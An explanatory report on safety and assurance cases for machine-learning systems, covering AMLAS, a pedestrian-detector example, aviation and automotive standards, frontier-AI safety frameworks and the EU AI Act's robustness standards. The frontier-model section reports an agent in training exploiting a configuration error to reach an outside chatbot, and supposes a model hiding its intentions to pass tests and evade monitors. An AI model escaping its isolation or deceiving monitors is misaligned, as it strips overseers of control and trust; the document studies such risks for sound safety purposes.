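Even after a pedestrian detector passes every planned test, someone must argue that the tests covered the right conditions, that the limits were strict enough, and that the car on the road runs the same software that was tested in the laboratory before the detector is allowed to control the brakes. Pan and colleagues hold that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and documented evidence. They call the written argument that combines these a "reliability case", and its evidence expires when the model, its data sources or its tools change.

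An argument that a system is fit for use is usually called an *assurance case*, or a *safety case* if it concerns safety. The standard for its form is ISO/IEC 15026-2. According to the public abstract of the first edition, *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC, 2011), a case contains a top-level claim, a systematic argument for it, and the evidence and explicit assumptions behind the argument. The argument usually runs through several levels of smaller claims.

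The current edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), sets minimum requirements for the structure of an assurance case and the meaning of its parts. It doesn't prescribe a notation and, according to its abstract, sets no requirements for the quality of the contents. A badly argued case can therefore conform to the standard, so conformity is only a reason to expect that a case is readable.

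### The six stages of AMLAS

The best-known method for filling in the contents for machine learning comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, wrote it mainly for networks that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Each stage produces evidence and a piece of the argument:

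1. *Scoping.* The team takes the safety requirements of the whole system and decides which of them the learned component has to meet. If a conventional component or a person can also catch an error, the learned component may need to do less.
2. *Requirements.* The team translates "identify pedestrians" into measurable limits on performance and robustness, and experts or a simulation check that these limits would keep the system safe.
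3. *Data management.* The team specifies what the data must contain, collects separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification, and checks each set against the specification.
4. *Model learning.* The developers train candidate models, record their main decisions and select a model using the internal test data.
5. *Verification.* People sufficiently independent of the developers test the chosen model on the verification data, prove properties of it, or do both.
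6. *Deployment.* The team installs the model in the system, tests the two together, and sets up checks that the assumptions behind the case still hold during use.

The second stage is difficult because ordinary performance metrics don't measure harm. Reading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph and reading it as 70 mph each count as one error, but the second is far more dangerous. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want limits on the outputs that the safety analysis has linked to hazards.

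In the third stage, data have to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. One example in the guidance is a system that reads 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction, which makes 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations. Few teams could collect data for every combination, so they are expected to identify the gaps and explain why each is acceptable. This lets a reviewer find the weak points.

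The developers must not see the verification data. The people who collect it should look for realistic ways to break the model, including combinations too rare to appear in ordinary data. Hawkins and colleagues also warn that proofs about tiny pixel changes give a safety engineer little information about how the model performs in rain.

By the sixth stage, the system can make up for some of the model's errors. In one example, a car's pedestrian detector needs to be right in 80% of frames, and the car acts on the majority result from several consecutive frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be right 94% of the time. If a parked van hides the pedestrian in all five, the vote doesn't help, so the case has to include evidence about how errors cluster.

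### A small case for a pedestrian detector

The table sets out a case for an invented detector that tells an emergency braking system when a pedestrian is ahead.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The detector meets the braking system's safety requirements throughout its domain |
| Domain of use | Town roads up to 50 km/h, by day and night, in dry weather or rain, with upright pedestrians |
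| Requirements | Misses a pedestrian within 50 metres in at most 7% of images; reports a false pedestrian in at most 0.1% |
| Data evidence | Recordings from three towns, which the developers never saw |
| Test evidence | 300 misses in 6,000 images of different pedestrians (5%); eight false reports in 20,000 images (0.04%) |
| Remaining doubts | The data include few wheelchair users, and nobody has tested a dirty lens |

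The 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 4.5% to 5.6%, so sampling error doesn't threaten the limit of 7%. The top claim needs more than that, however. The argument relies on three smaller claims:

- The test images represent the domain.
- The detector stays within both limits on those images.
- A detector within those limits is good enough for the braking system to be safe.

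The test results support only the claim about performance on the images. Evidence about the data has to support the claim that the images represent the domain, and the safety analysis has to justify the limits.

Suppose a reviewer notices that the team filmed only between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. in June. The 5% figure is still correct for those images, but they do not represent a domain that includes night, so the top claim fails. If the car does a quarter of its driving after dark and the detector misses 20% of pedestrians at night, the overall miss rate is 0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 20% = 8.75%, which exceeds the limit.

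A team that follows AMLAS should discover during data management, before the final test, that the data contain no night images. For a vehicle that operates at all hours, the guidance gives an example requirement that data come from all times of day and several kinds of lighting, including headlights and street lamps. Checking the data against that requirement would reveal the gap. If the team forgot to write the requirement, the data would pass the check, and the omission could go unnoticed until someone compared the requirements with the operating domain.

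The team can repair the case by collecting night images and testing again, or by restricting the domain to daylight. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that monitors the light level and hands control back to the driver when it gets too dark. That removes the need for night images but adds new claims that the light sensor works, the threshold is right, and the driver takes over in time, each of which needs its own evidence.

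### What a complete case revealed

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published a full case for a similar system in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK is an emergency braking system that exists only in a simulator, and its software is also published. The team deliberately chose an easy domain, with rural roads, clear daytime weather, a maximum speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The case still needed all 34 items that AMLAS calls for.

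The safety analysis identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the result may be fatal, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes without cause, the driver cannot counteract it. Each hazard therefore has its own requirement, and tuning the detector to reduce one often increases the other. Borg and colleagues found that the formula for choosing between candidate models determined this trade-off, so everyone on the project had to agree on the formula.

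Meeting one of SMIRK's numerical limits may not be enough to meet another. SMIRK must recognise pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy. It must also miss a pedestrian in no more than one image in 99% of groups of five consecutive images. With a 7% miss rate, which the first requirement allows, and independent errors, only about 96% of groups would meet that condition. The miss rate would have to fall to about 3.3% to reach 99%, so the second requirement is stricter unless misses are spread very evenly.

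The weakest part of the case is probably its description of pedestrians. Borg and colleagues took the population from the simulator's catalogue, which contained men and women in casual or business clothes, boys in jeans and male road workers, but no girls. Data that cover the whole catalogue can therefore still omit pedestrians found on real roads. The objects for testing false alarms included basic shapes from the same catalogue, and Borg and colleagues warn that simulated data limit the validity of such negative examples in particular. They also state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. The case is a valuable worked example because readers can see these limits for themselves.

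### When testing cannot show the failure rate

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment responding correctly to its inputs, such as when a sensor detects a hand near a saw and stops the blade. Its standards traditionally deal with faults, such as a broken wire or a programming error. But a detector can miss a pedestrian without any such fault. As Borg and colleagues explain, the car industry therefore supplements its functional-safety standard, ISO 26262, with ISO 21448, which covers hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation. Engineers test the dangerous scenarios they know, search for unknown ones, and estimate the risk from those they haven't found.

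By the 3/n rule, a direct test needs about 300 million demands without a failure to show that a braking system fails on at most one demand in 100 million. Engineers can instead add an independent monitor, such as a radar alongside a camera detector. Suppose each fails on one demand in 10,000, a rate that 30,000 failure-free trials would support. If their failures are independent, both fail together on one demand in 100 million. But if 1% of the camera's failures come from something that also disables the radar, such as wet snow across the front of the car, the joint failure rate is at least one in a million, or 100 times the limit. The difficult part of the argument is then showing that the failures are independent.

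A monitor can also protect against one hazard and worsen another. SMIRK's "safety cage" checks whether an image resembles the training data before the car brakes. This should prevent braking for strange objects, but it may also stop the car from braking for a pedestrian in a carnival costume.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 Technical Report on functional safety and AI, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are adequate for the first class. The second class needs additional methods to reduce the risk enough, and engineers can identify them. Nobody has yet identified such methods for the third. The report also distinguishes AI that makes safety decisions from AI that engineers have separated from the safety function so that it can't interfere with that function. Its options for a component that is hard to trust include adding a supervisor that keeps the system within safe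 limits. The committees planned a three-part successor, TS 22440, covering requirements, guidance and examples.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts the road vehicle safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI and calls for an assurance argument. It derives the AI component's requirements from the vehicle's, so a manufacturer that can't show that the component's failure rate is low enough can assign part of its task to another component or narrow the conditions of use.

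UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case. It sets no pass mark for driving performance. The developer has to make the case and address long lists of hazards and common mistakes, and an independent assessor reviews the result. The developer must also choose measurements that show whether the claims still hold during use. For the invented pedestrian detector, this might be how often the radar finds a person whom the camera missed. This approach is sensible because nobody can establish the failure rate in advance, but it means that the public shares the road with the system while the evidence is still being collected.

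Aviation has moved more cautiously. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a concept paper from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, as the agency's first usable guidance for Level 1 applications, in which AI assists a person. In 2024, EASA extended the guidance to cover people and AI working as a team. Where doubt about a network remains, EASA's approach allows for monitoring its output and switching to a conventional backup. The aerospace standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE formed a joint group to draft a process for developing and certifying aircraft systems that contain machine learning. The draft, known as ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe, starts with networks that no longer learn once they are in use, which makes it easier to link the evidence to the exact version that flies.

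All these approaches depend on knowing what the component is for, which is much harder with a general-purpose model.

### Safety cases for frontier models

Developers of the most capable AI models have borrowed the idea of a safety case, usually to argue that a model won't cause a catastrophe. Google DeepMind's safety framework of September 2025, for example, provided for a safety case review before the company released a model that had reached certain dangerous capabilities.

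In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI called this ideal "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that each new level of capability brings behaviour that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

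Its fuller account, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, followed on 18 November. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarised the main safeguards at each stage:

| Stage | Where the model runs | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal use | In staff's daily work | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
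| Public release | With outside customers | Alignment, classifiers and later investigation |

Here alignment means training the model to behave as its developers intend, and classifiers are programs that detect and block dangerous requests or actions. Before a model moves to the next stage, a safety review assesses the model and its safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the release. An internal advisory group may check the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

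OpenAI orders the stages this way because it has explicitly judged that it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. It therefore isolates models during research, before they have completed their safety training. Isolation becomes less useful once staff need the model to read their messages and edit their code, so the argument for internal use has to rest on different evidence from the argument for training.

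The account also includes evidence against the safeguards. On 20 September, an agent in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the job stopped only after another two and a half hours. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers. It can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That figure excludes the time taken to notice a problem and decide to act, which was by far the longer part of the delay in September. OpenAI has also made the stop automatic when a monitor detects that a model has reached the internet.

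OpenAI uses several layers of protection so that if one fails, the others can still limit the harm. But a model that hides its intentions could both pass the alignment tests and evade the monitors, just as snow can cover both a camera and a radar. A safety case would need evidence about layers failing together, as well as a score for each layer.

Outside review of these arguments is still limited. In October 2025, METR reviewed a pilot report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models was very low. METR agreed with the conclusion but disagreed with parts of the reasoning. This kind of review is useful because it shows readers that some of the support for a conclusion is disputed, even when the reviewer accepts the conclusion itself.

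Reviewers also need access to evidence that the developer didn't select. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers employee-like access, but the pilot programme the company announced in November 2026 appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) called the four assessors credible and their investigations valuable, but agreed that the terms fell short of the promise. An assessor with restricted access can still check whether a conclusion follows from the published evidence, but will find it much harder to tell whether an unfavourable test is missing.

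### The Nimrod review and its lessons

The best-known failure of a safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably come into contact with a very hot pipe. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser, and it should have identified this danger.

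Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and that the safety case became a paperwork exercise to confirm this. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued more generally in a 2011 paper on safety cases in certification that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and to overlook or explain away the rest. This confirmation bias gets worse if the case is made after the decision it is meant to justify. An AI developer who makes a safety case with a finished model and a launch date already set faces much the same problem.

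AMLAS partly addresses the timing, because the team builds the safety case in parallel with the component and can return to an earlier stage when a test fails. But it doesn't ensure that anyone acts on the result, so a company could follow all six stages and still treat the final argument as a formality.

Another objection is that a case can make a rough judgement look precise. Suppose a case needs ten claims to be true, and experts are 95% confident in each. Multiplying gives about 60% confidence in the whole case, which is correct only if the doubts are independent. The figure is 95% if the same mistake would make all ten claims false, and 50% if no two could be false at once. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed that proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments can produce implausible results. A list of the main doubts is usually more informative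 than a single percentage.

The strongest reply to these objections is to make the search for counterarguments part of the case. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby call a reason to doubt a claim a *defeater*, and want the team to look for, record and answer defeaters. For the pedestrian detector, "the test images contain no night scenes" is a defeater. The team can answer it by testing on night images or limiting the system to daytime use, and a later reviewer can check whether the answer is good enough. Another defeater, "nobody has tested a dirty lens", stays open until somebody tests one or shows that the car can detect the dirt.

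The Nimrod case also shows that recording doubts is not enough. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified when it presented the work as complete. A list of counterarguments protects people only if a reviewer reads it and has the authority to reject the safety case while serious counterarguments remain unanswered.

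## What does the EU AI Act require, and are its standards ready?

The EU AI Act lets public authorities keep an AI system off the market if its developer can't show that it is fit for use. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples are software that screens job applicants and AI that performs a safety function in a medical device. Most duties fall on the *provider*, the company that develops or commissions the system and sells it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system is a *deployer*.

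Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, so most of the Act does not apply directly to a car's pedestrian detector. Matching requirements are due to be added to those laws later.

### Article 15 and the duty to monitor

Article 15 requires a high-risk system to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life cycle. It adds four more specific duties:

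- The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it measured it, in the instructions for use.
- The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings. Backup systems and fail-safe plans are possible means.
- If the system keeps learning after its release, the provider must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become new training data.
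- The system must resist attempts to change its behaviour, for example through poisoned training data or adversarial examples.

Article 13 also requires the provider to tell users what level of robustness it has tested and what foreseeable circumstances could affect that level.

Article 15 sets no numerical thresholds for these requirements. If a program shortlisted 90% of strong job applicants when their CVs were text files but only 84% when they were scans, Article 15 would offer no way to decide whether that six-point drop was "appropriate". The requirement to perform consistently is close to the engineering idea of reliability, but it specifies no period or failure rate. Tamponi and colleagues point out that the Act acknowledges the lack of measurement methods by requiring the Commission to encourage their development.

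Under Article 72, the provider must also collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan, and check that the system still complies. The article sets no sample size or frequency. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for the plan by 2 September 2027. The template was originally going to be mandatory.

A draft standard on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, adds detail to the duty. According to the free sample from iTeh Standards, a system must record events automatically, and these can include changes in the accuracy of its predictions. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep the logs until someone can identify the harm and trace its cause. This rule is sensible because people may find out only months later that a system has harmed them.

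### The dates now in force

Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left its wording alone but postponed it:

- For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, education and biometric identification, it applies from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- For AI in products that fall under the EU laws in Annex I, such as medical devices, it applies from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

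The Omnibus also stopped the Act from applying directly to machinery. The Commission has to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

Late standards were one of the official reasons for the delay. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Commission proposed linking the start of the rules to the availability of standards and other support. The final law has fixed dates instead, so providers will have to comply with Article 15 even if there is still no robustness standard.

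Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly, and the exemption covers later copies of the same model. A provider that sells its first copy of a recruitment program in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the same program for years without meeting Article 15. If the system is intended for public authorities, the provider must comply by 2 August 2030. A network that is retrained every few months will stay exempt only if retraining does not count as a significant change in design.

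### What a harmonised standard changes

Providers don't have to follow a standard, but following a harmonised one gives them a presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that this presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, who have to show that the system does not comply. They can do this, for example, with evidence that the system fails in use.

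The presumption of conformity extends only to the legal requirements that a standard covers, which an annex to the standard lists clause by clause. CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286, on quality management, in July 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026). Because EN 18286 covers quality management, a provider that follows it will have no presumption that its product is robust, even once the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal.

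A missing standard can also prevent manufacturers from using an easier procedure, in which they assess their own products without an outside body. Some product laws allow this if the manufacturer has applied harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, the maker of a high-risk AI product may do this only if it has also applied standards that cover *all* the Act's requirements for such systems. Without a robustness standard, manufacturers can't meet this condition, even if all the other standards are ready. The only alternative is for the Commission to write its own "common specifications".

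### What happened to the robustness standard

In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity as three separate items. A timeline published by the Council of the EU shows that the first deadline was April 2025 and the second August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed both for robustness, and the text has changed shape several times:

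1. In November 2024, national experts received one working draft of a "trustworthiness framework", as StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024) records. StandICT.eu is an EU-funded programme that supports standards experts. The framework was to cover five of the ten areas, which were logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.
2. By May 2025, the committee had divided the framework in two. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists accuracy and robustness as Part 2, EN 18229-2. In December, ETUC expected this part to go out for public comment on 11 February 2026.
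3. By July 2026, Parts 1 to 3 covered logging, transparency and human oversight. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities, listed no part on accuracy or robustness among the main projects.
4. On 4 August 2026, new projects began for accuracy (Part 4) and robustness (Part 5).

DIN gives no reason for the last split, but the most likely one is speed. Each of the five parts now matches a separate item in the Commission's request, so the committee can finish the part on logging without waiting for agreement on robustness. The split also fits the other steps that CEN and CENELEC took in autumn 2025, when they adopted exceptional measures to speed up the AI standards and stopped registering new proposals outside the Commission's request. Commission officials blamed the delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, and StandICT.eu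 had advertised specifically for specialists in accuracy and robustness.

| Standard | Subject | Latest known step | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18229-1 | Logging | Sent out for public comment, May 2026 | May 2027 |
| EN 18229-2 | Transparency | Draft dated January 2027 | No date given |
| EN 18229-3 | Human oversight | In development, July 2026 | No date given |
| EN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project began, August 2026 | No date given |
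| EN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project began, August 2026 | No date given |
| EN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Sent out for public comment, May 2026 | January 2027 |

Judging roughly from the schedules of other projects, Part 5, the robustness standard, would be published between January and May 2028. The old Part 2 was supposed to take nine months from its start to public comment, and the schedules for the logging and cybersecurity standards allow eight to twelve months from public comment to publication. Part 5 would then appear after the rules start to apply to recruitment software but before they apply to medical devices, and the Commission would still have to review and cite it. The committee could be faster because it already has the text of the old Part 2, but the old Part 2 missed its own schedule.

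Little is public about what Part 5 will require. The old Part 2 was meant to include general requirements and a method for adapting them to particular fields and applications. The summary of Part 4 in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector", and doesn't mention such a method. DIN's entry for Part 5 has no summary. Its entry for Part 2 could mislead buyers, because it still lists the draft under its old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a summary that describes transparency.

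### Cybersecurity is further ahead

Article 15 classes adversarial examples under cybersecurity, whereas the draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 classes them under robustness. A provider that tests its network against both fog and adversarial attacks such as PGD will therefore need two European standards, while ISO covers both in one.

The cybersecurity standard, EN 18282, is the more advanced of the two. The Commission reviewed a working draft in 2025 and asked for so many improvements that the team rewrote it. The free sample of the May 2026 version, iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, includes the scope, principles and table of contents. For each kind of attack, the draft sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control it. The testing chapter covers poisoning, adversarial attacks, theft of confidential information and red teaming, with separate clauses on the attacker's assumed knowledge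 and on acceptance criteria.

These clauses cover subjects the ISO draft leaves out, but a table of contents doesn't show how demanding the tests are. One of the draft's principles lets a provider replace a technique that is "not reasonably attainable" with another measure if it justifies the choice in its technical documentation. How strict the standard is in practice will depend on which justifications authorities accept.

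Some providers may not need EN 18282. The Omnibus confirms that a product that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. There is no equivalent rule for robustness.

### What the Commission's scientists expect

In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's scientific service, says the standards need clear requirements because a document that offers only guidance can't create a presumption of conformity. It says they should protect people from the product, whereas existing international standards tend to protect the aims of the organisation that uses AI. They should also work for high-risk systems built on general-purpose models, so a recruitment agent based on a language model has to meet Article 15 too.

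| Area | What the JRC wants the standard to specify |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How to choose suitable metrics and thresholds, measure accuracy dependably and report it |
| Robustness | How to choose protective measures, and the conditions under which to measure, monitor and report robustness |
| Cybersecurity | How to assess and reduce security risks, with objectives that the provider verifies by testing |

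The JRC accepts that no standard can prescribe a threshold for every system. Instead, it wants providers to show that the thresholds they choose are appropriate to the risks. For the invented recruitment program, this means working out how many people the six-point drop affects. If 2,000 strong applicants a year send scanned CVs, 120 of them would miss the shortlist because of the drop. The provider would have to justify that number or have staff read the scanned CVs.

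The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 only partly meets these expectations, because it covers only neural networks and doesn't require the threshold to reflect harm to the people affected. It also doesn't allow for sampling error, but a European standard could easily correct this, since the statistics are the same in every sector.

### What a provider can use meanwhile

National authorities have started to publish guidance while the standards are unfinished. AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisor for AI, wrote a guide to robustness as part of its regulatory sandbox, a programme in which companies develop AI under official supervision. The guide isn't binding and creates no presumption of conformity. AESIA last revised it in December 2025, before the Omnibus, and it still names EN 18229-2 as the future basis for assessing robustness.

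AESIA's guide recommends technical and organisational measures. A system should detect when it is operating outside its intended domain and stop in a controlled way if it can no longer work within safe limits. The guide also covers redundancy, backup plans, monitoring, and ways to counter the gradual decline of systems that keep learning. The provider has to document its metrics and thresholds, how it obtained the results and how to interpret them. It can use a questionnaire to check its own work.

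For testing, AESIA uses the same four properties as ISO/IEC 24029-2 (stability, sensitivity, relevance and reachability) but applies them to other kinds of AI as well, such as decision trees. One worked example is a system that detects false reports in complaints. Small changes in wording shouldn't affect its answer, so the provider tests it as follows:

1. Take equal numbers of true and false complaints from the verification data.
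2. Prepare a broad list of Spanish words.
3. Produce new versions of each complaint by randomly changing 5% of its words.
4. Measure how the system's output varies between versions.

The test is easy to run and a useful start, but it has weaknesses. It changes ten words in a 200-word complaint, and if one of them is "not" or "knife", a different answer may be correct. Random changes are also unlikely to find the wording that misleads the system most, which someone filing a false complaint has a reason to look for. Finally, an average can hide the more serious error, which AESIA identifies as dismissing a true complaint. Suppose the test uses equal numbers of true and false complaints, and after the changes 3% of the true ones switch to "false" and 9% of the false ones switch to "true". The overall rate is 6%. It would be the same if the two figures were reversed, although three times as many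 victims would then be turned away. A provider should report the two rates separately.

Providers can also use the published ISO/IEC documents and organise their evidence as an assurance case. By 2 August 2027, every EU country must have at least one sandbox for testing under real conditions. The Omnibus also allows makers of products such as medical devices to run these tests outside a sandbox.

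### General standards or sector standards?

Tamponi and colleagues argue that a general standard will leave the most important decisions to the provider: which perturbations to test, which metrics to use and how large a loss of performance to accept. Two providers of similar products could then both claim to comply, even if one ran much harder tests than the other.

They think that three things should guide these decisions. The first is how the system will be used. A system that reads CT scans, for example, may have to cope with different scanners, radiation doses and patient sizes, as well as patients who have several diseases at once. The second is the type of data, since text can change at the level of letters, words or whole sentences. AESIA's test covers only words, so it would miss typing errors and changes of style. The third is the type of model, because some designs are more sensitive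 to certain changes than others.

Tamponi and colleagues propose standards in layers. General standards would set shared principles and terms, while sector standards would identify the relevant risks at each stage of a system's life and help providers choose tests. A shared online repository would collect these documents along with benchmarks and sandboxes. Providers could add new methods to it and report what they learned. The repository could change much faster than a standard, which takes years to revise.

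AESIA's guide gives the example of an AI-controlled insulin pump, whose output must stay within the manufacturer's recommended doses. This example supports the case for sector knowledge, because the limit comes from medicine and no general robustness standard could provide it.

The case for general standards is mainly practical. They cover systems that fit no sector, and a company that sells the same model to hospitals and banks can use one process for both. The JRC also says the core requirements should be in a small number of documents, with more specific ones where necessary. The committee is short of experts and hasn't yet finished one robustness standard, so a dozen would probably take much longer. Companies have little reason to tell competitors about their failures through the repository, and somebody would have to check what they contribute. The repository's methods would be informative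 only, so using them wouldn't give a presumption of conformity.

Both sides want general requirements with specific ones beneath them, but they disagree about how much the general requirements can achieve by themselves. The committee has begun some specific standards, such as those on evaluating computer vision and language processing. These are organised by technology instead of sector, and they concern the quality of results more than robustness. The Omnibus goes further for products by requiring the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with the AI Act and the product laws together. It contains no similar requirement for uses such as recruitment, where there is no equivalent of a recommended dose and providers most need help with thresholds.

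It is probably best to finish the general standard first and make it strict about method. It could require every provider to set thresholds before testing, relate them to harm and allow for sampling error. Sector standards could then add limits where experts know enough to agree on them.

### Who can read the standards?

Standards bodies charge even for documents that have legal effects. The draft of Part 1 of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers logging, costs at least €90.50. A reader also needs three other standards, because the draft makes parts of them binding. If each cost the same, all four would cost about €360.

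In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Commission's refusal to give two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, access to four harmonised standards, mostly on toys. The Commission had refused partly to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The Court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them. It did not abolish copyright in standards or order the standards bodies to provide them for free. Its reasoning depends on the legal effects of harmonised standards, so it does little to help someone who wants to read a draft or an ISO report.

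Standards bodies argue that sales pay for their work. A price of €360 matters little to a company that is about to spend far more on testing, but it is a bigger obstacle for researchers, journalists and people harmed by a system, who may need to check whether a test was adequate. Tamponi and colleagues observe that researchers often use other definitions of robustness because they can't freely read the official one.

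Access to the drafting process is also in dispute. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman after questions arose about the transparency of CEN and CENELEC and the range of experts on the AI committee. Consumer groups, trade unions and other non-profits take part, and anyone in a member country can comment during a public enquiry. But projects are confidential while the committee works on them, so outsiders usually see a text only after its main choices have been made.

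The United States relies on voluntary guidance instead. NIST publishes its AI risk framework and its outline for a testing standard for free. No law like the AI Act requires companies to follow either document, and companies that do follow them gain no presumption of conformity.
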